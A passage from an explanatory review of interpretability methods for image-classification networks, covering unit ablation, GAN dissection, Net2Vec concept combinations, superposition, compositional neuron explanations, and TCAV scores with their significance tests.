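Removing the top 20 units lowered accuracy over all scene categories only from 53.3% to 52.6%, while keeping only those 20 lowered it to 2.1%. The pattern was the same for other categories: removing each category's 20 most important units left accuracy on that category at 53.0% on average, while keeping only those 20 lowered it by an average of 3.6 points.

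The experiment shows that each category depends on a small group of units. It is weaker evidence for the labels, because the researchers chose the units by their importance and looked at the labels afterwards. Snow and mountains head the list for ski resorts, which is encouraging, but a unit labelled "snow" could equally be helping by responding to other bright surfaces. The labels get some broader support from the finding that units among the top four for many categories tended to match their concepts better than units that mattered to one category or none.

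### Networks trained to have fewer selective units

Ablation can also make important information look unimportant, because when several units carry the same information, removing any one of them has little effect. According to *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020), Amjad and colleagues got the same result as Morcos and colleagues when they removed single units, but found selectivity mildly beneficial when they removed many together.

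Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, raised a more basic objection. Removing a unit disturbs a network that learned to work with that unit in place, so the test can't show whether the network needed to develop selective units at all. They therefore changed the training objective, which normally measures the network's error, by adding a term that penalised or rewarded the average selectivity of its units.

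Penalising selectivity did little harm. An 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, became over 2% more accurate. A 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 kept its accuracy when selectivity was cut 2.5-fold, and lost about 2% when it was cut 20-fold, almost to zero. Rewarding selectivity made every network worse. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the networks had merely moved their selectivity from single units to mixtures of units, as a rotation would. They found that selectivity had mostly disappeared from the mixtures too.

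So a network can classify images well without class-selective units. This fits the rotation test, in which the network lost most of its nameable units but kept its accuracy. An ordinary network may still use the selective units it has, and the bedroom and ski resort results indicate that it does. Leavitt and Morcos also penalised only selectivity for classes, not for concepts such as wheels or snow, so their result doesn't show whether a network can do without concept-selective units.

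### Removing and adding objects in generated images

Better evidence that labels describe what units do comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which turn a list of random numbers into a realistic picture. Bau and colleagues dissected GANs by comparing the area where each unit was active with the objects in the finished picture. In one middle layer of a GAN that generates kitchens, 19 units matched objects and 41 matched parts of objects.

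In a network that generates pictures of churches and their surroundings, the researchers set to zero the 20 units in one layer with the highest IoU for trees. Over 10,000 generated pictures, the area covered by trees fell by 53.3%. The buildings stayed, and the network filled in walls and windows where trees had blocked them. The researchers had chosen these units for their match with a concept and then measured the change in that same concept, which the ski resort experiment did not do.

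They also did the reverse, forcing 20 units for doors to a high activation at a chosen place. If the place was on a building, a door usually appeared in a size and style that suited the building, but almost nothing happened if the place was in the sky or on a tree. A unit's effect therefore depends on what the rest of the network is doing at that spot.

The labels were still incomplete. Removing the 20 best tree units left nearly half the tree area in place, so other units must also help draw trees. In the kitchen network, the activity of one window unit predicted with 78.2% accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window, but the network often drew large windows while that unit was inactive.

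### How often a detector responds to something else

Calling a unit an "airplane detector" suggests that it responds to airplanes and little else. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, tested this by counting how many images of an object a unit misses and how many other images activate it.

Their main example is a unit in one of AlexNet's fully connected layers. Of the 60 images that activate it most, 59 show Monarch butterflies, which passes the 75% threshold that Zhou and colleagues used for object detectors in 2014. But those 59 are only about 5% of the 1,241 Monarch images in the collection, and another 72 do not activate the unit at all. Lowering the activation threshold to include more Monarchs also includes other images. At the threshold that best balances missed Monarchs against wrongly included images, over 99% of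 the included images show something else.

That last figure sounds worse than it is, because it depends heavily on how rare the object is. Gale and colleagues used about 720,000 images, of which roughly one in 580 was a Monarch. A unit that wrongly passed only a tenth of the other images would still pass 58 of them for every Monarch in the set. The same arithmetic applies to VGG's airplane unit. If its 85.6% accuracy held equally for airplanes and other images, and it were given one image from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, it would pass about 2 airplanes and 144 other things. The unit carries a good deal of information about airplanes, but most of the images that activate it above that threshold are not of airplanes.

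Gale and colleagues then tested units that network dissection had labelled "bus" in VGG and GoogLeNet, using 100,000 ImageNet images, of which 300 showed buses. Among the 100 images that activated each unit most, the best unit had 58 buses and several units had none, including one with an IoU of 0.11. A random set of 100 images would contain fewer than one bus on average, so the better units strongly favour buses. The results are also roughly what one would expect from the low IoU cut-off, which allows most of a unit's active area to lie outside the concept.

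The comparison is somewhat unfair to dissection, because each ImageNet photograph has only one label, so a street scene with a bus in the background would count as an error. Even so, a unit with no buses in its top 100 is hard to describe as a bus detector. Gale and colleagues suggest that such units respond to unknown features that are weakly correlated with the object. They accept that how selective a unit must be to be called a "detector" is partly a question of terminology.

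### Measuring interpretability without a list

All of these tests start from a named class or concept. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) measures interpretability without names, by testing whether people can predict what activates a unit. A participant sees nine images that activate the unit strongly and nine that activate it weakly, then looks at two new images and chooses the one they think activates it more. The unit's score is the share of correct answers, so guessing gives 50%. A unit that responds to a pattern nobody has a word for can still score 100%.

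The researchers tested 767 units from nine networks, and 76,000 answers passed their quality checks. They estimated that covering all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000, whereas network dissection needs only computer time.

With photographs as examples, people were right about 80% of the time, and most differences between networks were not statistically significant. None of the eight other networks did better than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine. ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, the newest designs in the test, did worse. Training on 400 million images instead of about one million did not improve results overall.

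This ranking disagrees with network dissection's, which put ResNet and DenseNet well ahead of GoogLeNet, but the two methods measure different things. Dissection counts the different concepts in one late layer, which favors wide layers. Zimmermann and colleagues averaged over units drawn at random from many layers, so width gave no advantage. ResNet could easily cover more concepts than GoogLeNet without its typical unit being any clearer. The studies also used different versions of ResNet and DenseNet, and the nine networks did not include AlexNet or VGG.

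Godfrey and colleagues found that few ConvNeXt units matched listed concepts, and workers also found the network's units harder to predict. A shortage of suitable words on the list can't fully explain both results, because the workers didn't need words to make their predictions.

The 80% applies only to the easiest version of the task, in which the new images come from the extremes of a unit's range. For two ResNets, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with a strongly activating image from around the 99th percentile, which still activates the unit more than almost all other images do. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it dropped further at the 95th percentile. Units that were easy to predict at the extremes were not always easy to predict at these lower percentiles. Network dissection bases its labels on a similarly narrow range, the top 0.5% or 1% of a unit's activations, so a good match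 there is weak evidence of what the unit does at lower activations.

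## Concepts spread over several units, and units that respond to several concepts

Network dissection gives each unit at most one label and compares each concept with one unit at a time. It can therefore miss a concept spread over several units when no single unit matches it well. It also gives an incomplete description of a unit that responds to several unrelated concepts.

Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, argue that some spreading is unavoidable because a layer usually has far fewer units than the concepts a network may need to interpret a complicated scene. The last convolutional layer of AlexNet has 256 units, while the Broden list has 1,197 concepts. If each unit responded to only one concept, at least 941 concepts would have no unit. A network may not need every concept on the list, so the count can't show which concepts are spread over several units. To find out, Fong and Vedaldi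 compared combinations of units with single units.

### One weight per unit

For each concept, Net2Vec learns how to combine all the units of a layer into one map. It first turns each unit's activation map into ones and zeros, using the same 0.5% threshold as network dissection. It then multiplies each map by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a number between 0 and 1:

M(x; w) = σ( Σₖ wₖ · 1[Aₖ(x) > Tₖ] )

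Aₖ(x) is the activation of unit k on image x, Tₖ is the unit's threshold and wₖ is its weight. The term 1[…] equals 1 where the condition in brackets holds and 0 elsewhere. The function σ(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts the weighted sum to a value between 0 and 1. A pixel counts as part of the concept if M is above ½, which happens exactly when the weighted sum is positive.

Suppose the weights for "dog" are 0.9 for a fur unit, 0.6 for a muzzle unit and −1.2 for a unit that responds to cats' ears. A pixel where the fur and muzzle units are both active has a sum of 1.5 and counts as dog, while a pixel where the fur and cat-ear units are active has a sum of −0.3 and does not. Giving one unit a weight of 1 and all the others 0 reproduces that unit's own mask, so a single unit is a special case of the combination.

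Fong and Vedaldi applied this to an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, using the 682 Broden concepts that have outlines. They chose the weights and the best single unit on one set of images, then compared the IoU of the weighted combination with that of the single unit on another set. Unlike network dissection, they calculated the IoU only on images that contain the concept, so activity in other images did not lower a combination's score. A second task, covering 1,189 concepts, partly addresses this. It uses a weighted sum of the units' average activations to predict whether a photograph contains the concept, and half of the test photographs do not.

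### How many units a concept takes

The table gives the share of concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single unit:

| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlining the concept | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Detecting it in a photograph | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

For certain colours, the combination of units did up to four times as well as the best single unit. Single units also missed many examples completely. In many photographs, for instance, the best unit for dogs had no overlap with the dog.

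Fong and Vedaldi tested how many units a concept takes by keeping only the units with the largest weights and retraining those weights. In the last layer, outlining worked best with about 8 units for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. In the detection task, performance on scenes was close to its best with 15 units, and most categories levelled off by 50. An object therefore seems to involve a small part of the layer, about 6% of its 256 units.

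These numbers measure what the training procedure could use, which may differ from what the network itself uses. For materials and parts, adding more units made outlining worse, although ideal training would have given the extra units a weight of zero.

Combinations of units helped most in self-supervised networks, where they did five to six times as well as single units, compared with two to four times in networks trained on labels. Network dissection had found few object detectors in self-supervised networks, perhaps partly because these networks spread objects over more units.

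### Why rare and small concepts did worse

In the last layer, for 24.3% of the concepts, the best single unit still outlined the concept better than the combination did. This is weak evidence that those concepts have units of their own, because the combination's failures have a more ordinary explanation. Most of these concepts had only 10 to 100 training images, so the combination, with 256 weights to set, could fit accidental features of those images and then do badly on new ones. The others were very small objects, covering less than 1% of an image on average. Training was unstable for them, and the layer's map is too coarse to outline them well.

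The detection task shows the same pattern. Of 133 concepts that failed in the last layer, 103 had at most 20 training photographs, and all but one had fewer than 100. More labelled images might have reversed many of these results.

### Fitted and random combinations

Net2Vec fits each mixture of units to a concept, so its results are compatible with the rotation test, in which Zhou and colleagues found that random mixtures of units match far fewer concepts than individual units do.

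The difference is easiest to see with the cosine, which measures how closely two directions agree. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. Suppose the best direction for dogs has a weight of 0.7 on one unit and smaller weights on 15 others, with a total length of 1. Its cosine with that one unit is 0.7. Its cosine with a random mixture of 256 units is typically about 1/16, and even the closest of 256 rotated axes will rarely reach 0.25. The unit is then a much better dog detector than any rotated axis, and the fitted direction is better still. (Net2Vec combines maps of ones and zeros instead of the raw activations, so the comparison is only approximate.)

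From the third layer on, units that matched a concept better on their own also tended to get larger learned weights in the combination, and this correlation was statistically significant for about 80% of the concepts. Labels for single units are therefore informative, but each usually identifies only one of several units that contribute to representing a concept.

Godfrey and colleagues reached a similar result without concept labels. They trained small networks on CIFAR-10 from different random starting weights, then used an added layer to connect the lower layers of one network to the upper layers of another. When the connecting layer could mix units freely, the joined network was nearly as accurate as the originals. When it could only reorder and rescale units, accuracy dropped noticeably, though by less than 10% at all but one layer. Reordering and rescaling would have been enough if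 both networks had represented the same features with one unit each.

### What one set of weights leaves out

The weights for a concept form a vector, so Fong and Vedaldi could also measure how similar two concepts are inside the network. When they trained the weights to outline concepts, the closest vector to "dog" was "cat", with a cosine of 0.81. When they trained the weights to detect concepts in whole photographs, the closest were "muzzle" and "paw", which appear in the same pictures as dogs. A vector learned from whole photographs can therefore reflect things that tend to appear with the concept. Fong and Vedaldi also added and subtracted vectors. "Grass" plus "blue" minus "green" came closest to "sky", although the cosine was only 0.17.

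A single vector also averages over all the examples of a concept. Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, instead fitted a separate vector to each image. The vectors for one concept often formed several groups, and vectors for different concepts overlapped, as those for cars, buses and trucks did in one network built to locate objects. Mikriukov and colleagues found that a single vector fitted to as few as 50 to 100 images can average out the smaller groups.

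### More features than units

A layer may also represent more features than it has units, which is known as superposition. A feature here is any property the network represents, whether or not people have a word for it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) describes superposition as one type of distributed representation. Features spread over several units don't always interfere with each other, because a layer can spread two features over two units and still keep their directions at right angles. When there are more features than units, some directions have to overlap.

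*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example with three colours and two units. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. To read out a colour, a later layer can multiply each unit's activation by the matching number in that colour's direction and add the results. Pure red gives 1 for red and −1/2 for green and for blue. Setting negative values to zero, as ReLU does, leaves the correct answer. But if all three colours are present in equal amounts, their directions cancel to (0, 0), the same activations as when no colour is present.

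The arrangement works well only if features seldom occur together. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse a unit that stores two features, one raising its activation by 1 and the other lowering it by 1. Each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other. A readout with ReLU makes mistakes only when both are present, and it recovers 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% for features present in 1% of images. The best readout without ReLU recovers only 50%, however rare the features are. A low score from a linear classifier therefore does not prove that a layer lacks a feature.

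Superposition is a natural explanation for polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated concepts, but it is not the only one. If two features lie at right angles to each other but at 45 degrees to the axes of two units, both units respond to both features without any superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites work in which polysemantic units arose even though features did not outnumber units. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much each explanation contributes in trained networks. This matters in practice because superposition is the main reason for using sparse autoencoders, which look for more directions than a layer has units.

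### One unit for many concepts

Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each unit was the best match for. In the outlining task, about 15% of the units in the first layer and several units in later layers were each the best match for 20 or more concepts, while many units were not the best match for any.

Some of this sharing results from the counting method, which assigns every concept a best unit, however poor the match. The first layer of this AlexNet has 64 units for 682 concepts, so its units must average 10.7 concepts each. The average in the last layer is 2.7, so a unit with 20 concepts is more surprising there.

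A unit that matches several concepts may be responding to one thing they have in common. Unit 66 in the last layer matched sheep, horses and cows, and the images suggest that it responds to the torsos of farm animals, a concept Broden doesn't include. Researchers need to see several of a unit's concepts together to distinguish units like this one from truly polysemantic units.

### Describing a unit with a formula

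Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, replaced a unit's single label with a formula that joins listed concepts by AND, OR and NOT. The formula applies to each pixel, so "water OR river" covers every pixel labeled water, river or both, and "water AND NOT blue" covers the water pixels that are not blue. The IoU between the area a formula covers and the unit's mask is computed as it is for a single concept.

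The example below uses six pixels. The ones and zeros for the unit and the three concepts come from an illustration in *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2026). The concept names are invented.

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit active | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | |
| pool | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2/4 |
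| blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| water | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/5 |
| pool AND blue | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| (water AND NOT blue) OR pool | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3/4 |

The best single concept is "pool". Adding "AND blue" removes pixel 4, where the unit is inactive. The last formula still includes pixel 4 but also includes pixel 3, and it has the highest IoU of any formula that uses each concept at most once.

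A computer can try every formula built from a list of three concepts, but a list of 1,198 concepts gives about 15 billion formulas of three concepts joined by AND, OR or AND NOT. Mu and Andreas therefore used beam search, which keeps only the most promising formulas at each step. The computer scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these to every other concept in every permitted way, scores the results and again keeps the ten best. It repeats this step until the formulas reach a maximum length.

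Beam search can miss the best formula. If it kept only two formulas at each step in the six-pixel example, the second step would leave "pool AND blue" (2/3) and "blue OR water" (3/5) and discard "water AND NOT blue" (1/3). No formula built from the remaining two scores above 2/3, so the search would never reach the formula that scores 3/4.

### What the formulas showed

Mu and Andreas applied the search to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of an 18-layer ResNet trained on 365 scene categories. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten, and longer formulas added little. The researchers then examined 128 randomly chosen units by hand:

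- **50 units** had formulas whose concepts are related in meaning, such as kinds of tower.
- **28 units** had formulas whose concepts look alike in some way but are not obviously related in meaning. One unit responded to vertical rails, for example.
- **10 units** responded to a narrower version of a listed concept, such as water that is not blue.
- **40 units** were polysemantic, because at least some of their concepts were unrelated.

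69% of the units had a coherent meaning and 31% were polysemantic. This split depends on what the researchers noticed. They may have overlooked a property shared by concepts that look unrelated. They may also have seen a connection that the network does not use, since it is easy to find some connection in a list of ten concepts.

Mu and Andreas also take the variety of the formulas as a sign that units are specialised. With one concept per unit, only 42% of the labels belonged to a single unit. The figure rose to 97% with up to three concepts and 100% with up to ten. This is weak evidence, because so many formulas are possible that even two units with very similar behaviour would seldom get the same one.

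Later versions changed parts of the procedure. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), for instance, builds formulas from open vocabularies.

### Formulas for weaker activations

Like network dissection, Mu and Andreas looked only at each unit's top 0.5% of activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided all of a unit's non-zero activations into five ranges. They then searched for a formula of up to three concepts for each range. The results for the 18-layer ResNet were:

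| Activation range | Mean IoU | Units with a "default" formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (weakest) | 0.27 | 93% |
| 2 | 0.15 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.12 | 1% |
| 4 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 5 (strongest) | 0.09 | 0% |

A default formula is typically a list of colours, such as "black OR blue OR grey". La Rosa and colleagues ran the same search on untrained networks, whose weights are random, and got formulas of this kind in every range. So although the weakest range has the highest IoU in the table, most of its formulas are no more informative than those for an untrained network.

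Size explains much of this. Weak activations cover a large part of the images, and so do common colours. If each covered a random half of the pixels, their IoU would be 1/3. An IoU of 0.09 for a small area can therefore be better evidence of a match than 0.27 for a large one.

In the middle and upper ranges, the formulas were more specific. Some units responded to general concepts such as buildings or sky at lower activations and to more particular objects at higher ones. Others responded to unrelated concepts in different ranges, such as unit 368, which responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks.

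La Rosa and colleagues examined 128 units by hand and judged about 85% to be polysemantic over the full range of activations. Mu and Andreas found 31% at the highest activations, but the two figures are not directly comparable. La Rosa and colleagues described each unit with five formulas of three concepts, or up to 15 concepts in all, and counted a unit as coherent only if all its formulas were related. They also caution that their judgements were subjective.

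### How good the search results are

La Rosa and Gilpin developed an algorithm that is guaranteed to find the best formula up to a given length, provided the formula adds concepts one at a time and never repeats one. For each partial formula, the algorithm calculates the highest and lowest IoU that could result from adding more concepts. If the highest possible IoU for one formula is below the lowest for another, it drops the first formula and everything that could be built from it. With Broden's concepts, the algorithm took about 96 minutes per unit of the 18-layer ResNet, roughly as long as an ordinary beam search.

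They compared these formulas with the results of a beam search that kept five at each step:

| | ResNet-18 | AlexNet | DenseNet-161 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units for which beam search did not find the optimal formula | 9% | 23% | 39% |
| Mean IoU of the beam-search formulas for those units | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mean IoU of the optimal formulas | 0.077 | 0.049 | 0.041 |

These results are for Broden, where labels overlap and one pixel can be "table", "white" and "dining room" at once. If labels never overlap, AND selects no pixels and AND NOT removes none, so only OR is useful and the search is much simpler.

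The differences in IoU are tiny, and some formulas counted as non-optimal have the same IoU as the optimal one. But in 73% to 93% of the cases where the results differed, the two formulas named different concepts, so a formula can score very close to the best and still describe the unit differently.

Even formulas with the same score can suggest different things about a unit. Beam search described one unit as "(ball pit OR flower) AND NOT dining room". This seems to mean that the unit ignores ball pits in dining rooms, but the dataset has no examples of them. The optimal algorithm returned "(flower AND NOT dining room) OR ball pit", which covers the same pixels without suggesting that untested exception.

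### When a formula describes a unit

Allowing more concepts in a formula can never lower the best possible IoU, because the shorter formulas remain available. La Rosa and Gilpin note that with no limit on length, the best IoU would approach 1. Some of the rise from 0.059 to 0.099 would therefore occur even for a unit whose activity had no meaning. Comparing this rise with the rise in an untrained network would show how much of it comes from the longer formulas alone.

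IoU is a reasonable measure. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 ways of scoring a description, and IoU was one of only five that passed its checks. In one example, a unit is active for two dogs and a cat but not for a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. "Pet" and the formula "dog OR cat" both have an IoU of 1, compared with 0.67 for "dog" and 0.5 for "animal". Only a new image, such as one of a hamster, could show which of the top two descriptions is right.

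Oikarinen and colleagues recommend scoring a description on different images from those used to find it. Fong and Vedaldi did this for their combinations, but Mu and Andreas reported the IoU on the images they had searched. Reusing the same images is riskiest for rare concepts, which can end up in a formula because of a chance match in a few photographs.

*On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods* (2024) tested units on new images by searching Google Images for each unit's label and counting how many of the results activated the unit. If a label joined two concepts, the search had to match both. A unit labelled "crosswalk" responded to 88.7% of the crosswalk images, but also to 28.9% of the images found with other labels.

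*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) later used the same method to examine 64 units in another network. For 32 of them, at least 80% of the images found using the unit's label activated the unit. One of the 32 had the label "snow, mountain", which scored 0.998 out of 1 for its fit to the original labelled images. Among new images, 80% of those showing snow and mountains activated the unit, but so did about 40% of the others. At those rates, if one photograph in 20 showed snowy mountains, only about a tenth of the photographs that activated the unit would show them. These labels came from a different search procedure, so the results don't give an error rate for Mu and Andreas's formulas, but they do show that a label can fit the original images almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to which new images activate the unit.

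Researchers can also test a formula by using it to predict how editing an image will change the network's classification. Mu and Andreas found that a unit for non-blue water contributed strongly to the category "swimming hole". When they turned the water in one photograph blue, the network's classification changed to "grotto", and other networks made the same mistake. Another unit contributed to "clean room" and also responded to igloos. Pasting an igloo into a picture of a corridor changed the classification to "clean room", but only in the network they had analysed. These edits are better evidence than a higher IoU because the formulas correctly predicted the effects of changes that the search had not used. But the researchers picked the examples by hand, and some depended on the size and position of the pasted object, so they do not show how often such predictions succeed.

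Examining a unit's inputs can help to decide whether an OR joins unrelated concepts. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hesse and colleagues split a polysemantic unit into several units that each respond to one concept, by separating the patterns of earlier-layer activity that feed into it. If windmills and closets activate a unit through different patterns, the unit probably combines two features. If the pattern is the same for both, they may share a visual property that is missing from the concept list.

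## How concept activation vectors find and test a direction

Fong and Vedaldi's combinations show how well the units of a layer can together outline or detect a concept, but not whether the network uses the concept to classify images. Kim and colleagues' method, posted in 2017 and published in 2018, fits a direction to a concept and then tests whether moving along it changes the network's score for a class. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether the network encodes the concept from whether it uses the concept for its prediction.

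### From example images to a direction

To test whether stripes matter when a network classifies zebras, an analyst collects images of striped things and a set of random images, then chooses a layer of the network. The analyst trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in that layer. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the unit vector perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing toward the striped images.

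In a layer with two units, A and B, the striped images might have average activations of (4, 5) and the random images (1, 1). Subtracting the second average from the first gives (3, 4), which has length √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing by 5 gives the CAV (0.6, 0.8). This is the simplest way to fit a CAV, and Martin (2019) recommends it in *Interpretable Machine Learning* because the results vary less between runs. According to Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) in *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, the default in the code that Kim and colleagues released is a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap on either side.

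A linear classifier can easily separate a few dozen example images from random ones by chance. Martin lists layers in Inception v3, a successor to GoogLeNet, with 81,920 to 352,800 activations per image. With 100 images and that many axes, a linear classifier can almost always separate two arbitrary groups, so perfect separation of the training images is not evidence that the layer encodes the concept.

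For this reason Kim and colleagues measured the CAVs' accuracy on images held back from training. CAVs for colours were accurate in every layer, while those for objects and people became more accurate in later layers. Network dissection had shown a similar progression in single units.

To check some CAVs, they also sorted other images by how closely their activations pointed in the CAV's direction. When they sorted pictures of stripes with a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes. With a CAV for "model women", the top three pictures of neckties all showed women wearing them. The first result suggests that a CAV, like Fong and Vedaldi's vectors for whole photographs, can pick up things that merely tend to appear with the concept, such as the pinstripes on suits.

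In another check, the researchers started from a random image and altered it to raise its activation along a CAV. The resulting patterns for knitted fabric, corgis and Siberian huskies looked like those concepts. Martin repeated this exercise and warns that people who know which concept to expect are easily persuaded that they see it.

### From a direction to a score

To test whether a class depends on the concept, the computer takes an image of that class and calculates how fast the class score changes as the activations move along the CAV. Kim and colleagues call this rate the conceptual sensitivity:

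S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] ÷ ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

f(x) is the list of activations that image x produces in the layer, and v is the CAV. The function h is the rest of the network, which turns those activations into a score for the class. The first expression takes a small step of length ε along the CAV and divides the change in the score by ε. The second gives the same result with less work: multiply each slope in the gradient ∇h by the matching number in v, and add up the products.

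The TCAV score ("testing with CAVs") is the share of the class's images with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = (number of images in the class with S(x) > 0) ÷ (number of images in the class)

Here is the calculation for four zebra photographs and the CAV (0.6, 0.8):

| Photograph | Gradient of the zebra score | Sensitivity | Counts as positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 = 1.0 | yes |
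| 2 | (0.5, −1) | 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 | no |
| 3 | (2, −1) | 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 | yes |
| 4 | (−0.2, 1) | −0.12 + 0.8 = 0.68 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75. The score depends only on the signs, so sensitivities of 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 and −5 would also give 0.75, even though the average effect of the step would be strongly negative. A TCAV score of 0.75 means that the step raises the class score on three quarters of the images, not that stripes account for 75% of the decision.

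Kim and colleagues note that one could also use the sizes of the sensitivities. Schnoor and colleagues do this by replacing each vote of 0 or 1 with Φ(αS). Φ is a smooth curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals 0.5 when the sensitivity S is zero, and α sets how steep it is. With α = 1, the four photographs contribute 0.84, 0.31, 0.66 and 0.75, and the score falls to 0.64. A sensitivity close to zero now counts as about half a vote, whereas in the original score a tiny change in the CAV can flip the vote from 0 to 1.

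A positive sensitivity also does not guarantee that the network becomes more likely to predict "zebra". The function h gives the raw score for one class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score. If a step towards "striped" raises the zebra score by 1 and the tiger score by 2, the zebra sensitivity is positive even though the tiger score has risen relative to the zebra score.

A TCAV score of 1 means less in a late layer than in a middle layer. If a layer feeds straight into the class scores, each class score is a fixed weighted sum of that layer's activations. Its gradient is then the same for every image, so all the sensitivities have the same sign and the TCAV score is either 0 or 1, whatever the concept. In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) found that scores from their own version of the method moved towards the extremes in later layers,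 and gave this as the reason.

### Testing the score against chance

Treating random images as a concept also yields a CAV, and its score can be far from 0.5. To guard against this, Kim and colleagues repeat the training, typically 500 times, with a different batch of random images each time. A meaningless direction should raise the class score about as often as it lowers it, so they expect its scores to average 0.5. They run a two-sided t-test, which compares the average's distance from 0.5 with how much the scores vary, and discard the concept if chance could easily explain the difference. They also halve the significance threshold because they test two hypotheses.

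An example from Martin shows why one run is not enough. In a late layer of Inception v3, 146 of 150 zebra photographs had a positive sensitivity to "striped", a TCAV score of 0.97. But over 100 runs in the same layer, with different random images and training splits, the score averaged 0.48 with a standard deviation of 0.28, which would fail the test because the average is so close to 0.5. In an earlier layer, the average was 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.05, which would pass easily.

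Passing the test shows that the average score differs reliably from 0.5, but the difference can be very small if there are enough runs. Wenkmann and Garreau show that the variance of the average is inversely proportional to the number of runs. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and the significance threshold is 5%, halved to 2.5%. With 10 runs, the average has to differ from 0.5 by about 0.085 to pass. With 500 runs, a difference of 0.01 is enough, so a concept with an average score of 0.51 could count as significant. Readers therefore need to see the score as well as the test result.

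A more serious problem is that the runs are not fully independent. *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) reports that, in practice, every run uses the same concept images and changes only the random ones. Suppose the "concept" were 50 random photographs. By chance, they would differ slightly from random photographs in general, and all 500 runs would share that difference. The average score could then settle slightly above or below 0.5, and with enough runs the test would accept a meaningless concept.

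In a somewhat different test, Nicolson and colleagues train 30 CAVs per concept, compare their scores with those of CAVs trained on pairs of random sets, and require a p-value below 0.01. This test no longer assumes that random directions average exactly 0.5, although they usually come close. But the 30 CAVs still share the same concept images, so the result still depends on which images the analyst happened to collect.

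Pfau and colleagues tested how often the t-test accepts irrelevant concepts. They paired two classes with concepts that seemed unrelated to them, aprons with colour and great white sharks with texture, and examined five layers of GoogLeNet. The t-test found a significant effect in every layer for both pairs. They then used a permutation test, which repeatedly shuffles the labels of the concept images and other images and checks how often the shuffled labels give a score at least as far from neutral as the real labels do. With this test and their own measure of sensitivity, no result was significant after correction for multiple tests.

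The change of test explains only part of the improvement. When Pfau and colleagues kept the original kind of sensitivity and changed only the test, 60% of the results for sharks were still significant before correction. Nobody is certain that GoogLeNet ignores texture when it recognises a shark, so some of these results may be real. Still, a test that finds every pair significant in every layer can't help an analyst decide which concepts matter.

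### Comparing related concepts

CAVs for related concepts, such as brown hair and black hair, often point in similar directions. To tell them apart, Kim and colleagues make a relative CAV by training a classifier to separate one concept from the other, instead of from random images. With three textures, they train one classifier to separate stripes from a pool of dots and meshes, and do the same for dots and for meshes.

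A relative CAV measures less than an ordinary one because it only compares concepts with each other. With only two concepts, such as brown and black hair, the CAV for brown against black is the exact opposite of the CAV for black against brown. Every sensitivity changes sign, so the two TCAV scores add up to 1 unless some sensitivities are exactly zero. If one TCAV score is 0.9, the other is 0.1, even if both concepts raise the class score. Suppose a step towards brown hair raises the class score by 2 and an equal step towards black hair raises it by 1. The CAV that points from black to brown has a positive sensitivity, so the opposite CAV has a negative one, and black hair appears to count against the class.

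Many of Kim and colleagues' results use relative CAVs. In these results, a high score for "striped" means that stripes push the network's output towards the class more than the other textures in the comparison do.

### Stripes, arms, gender and race

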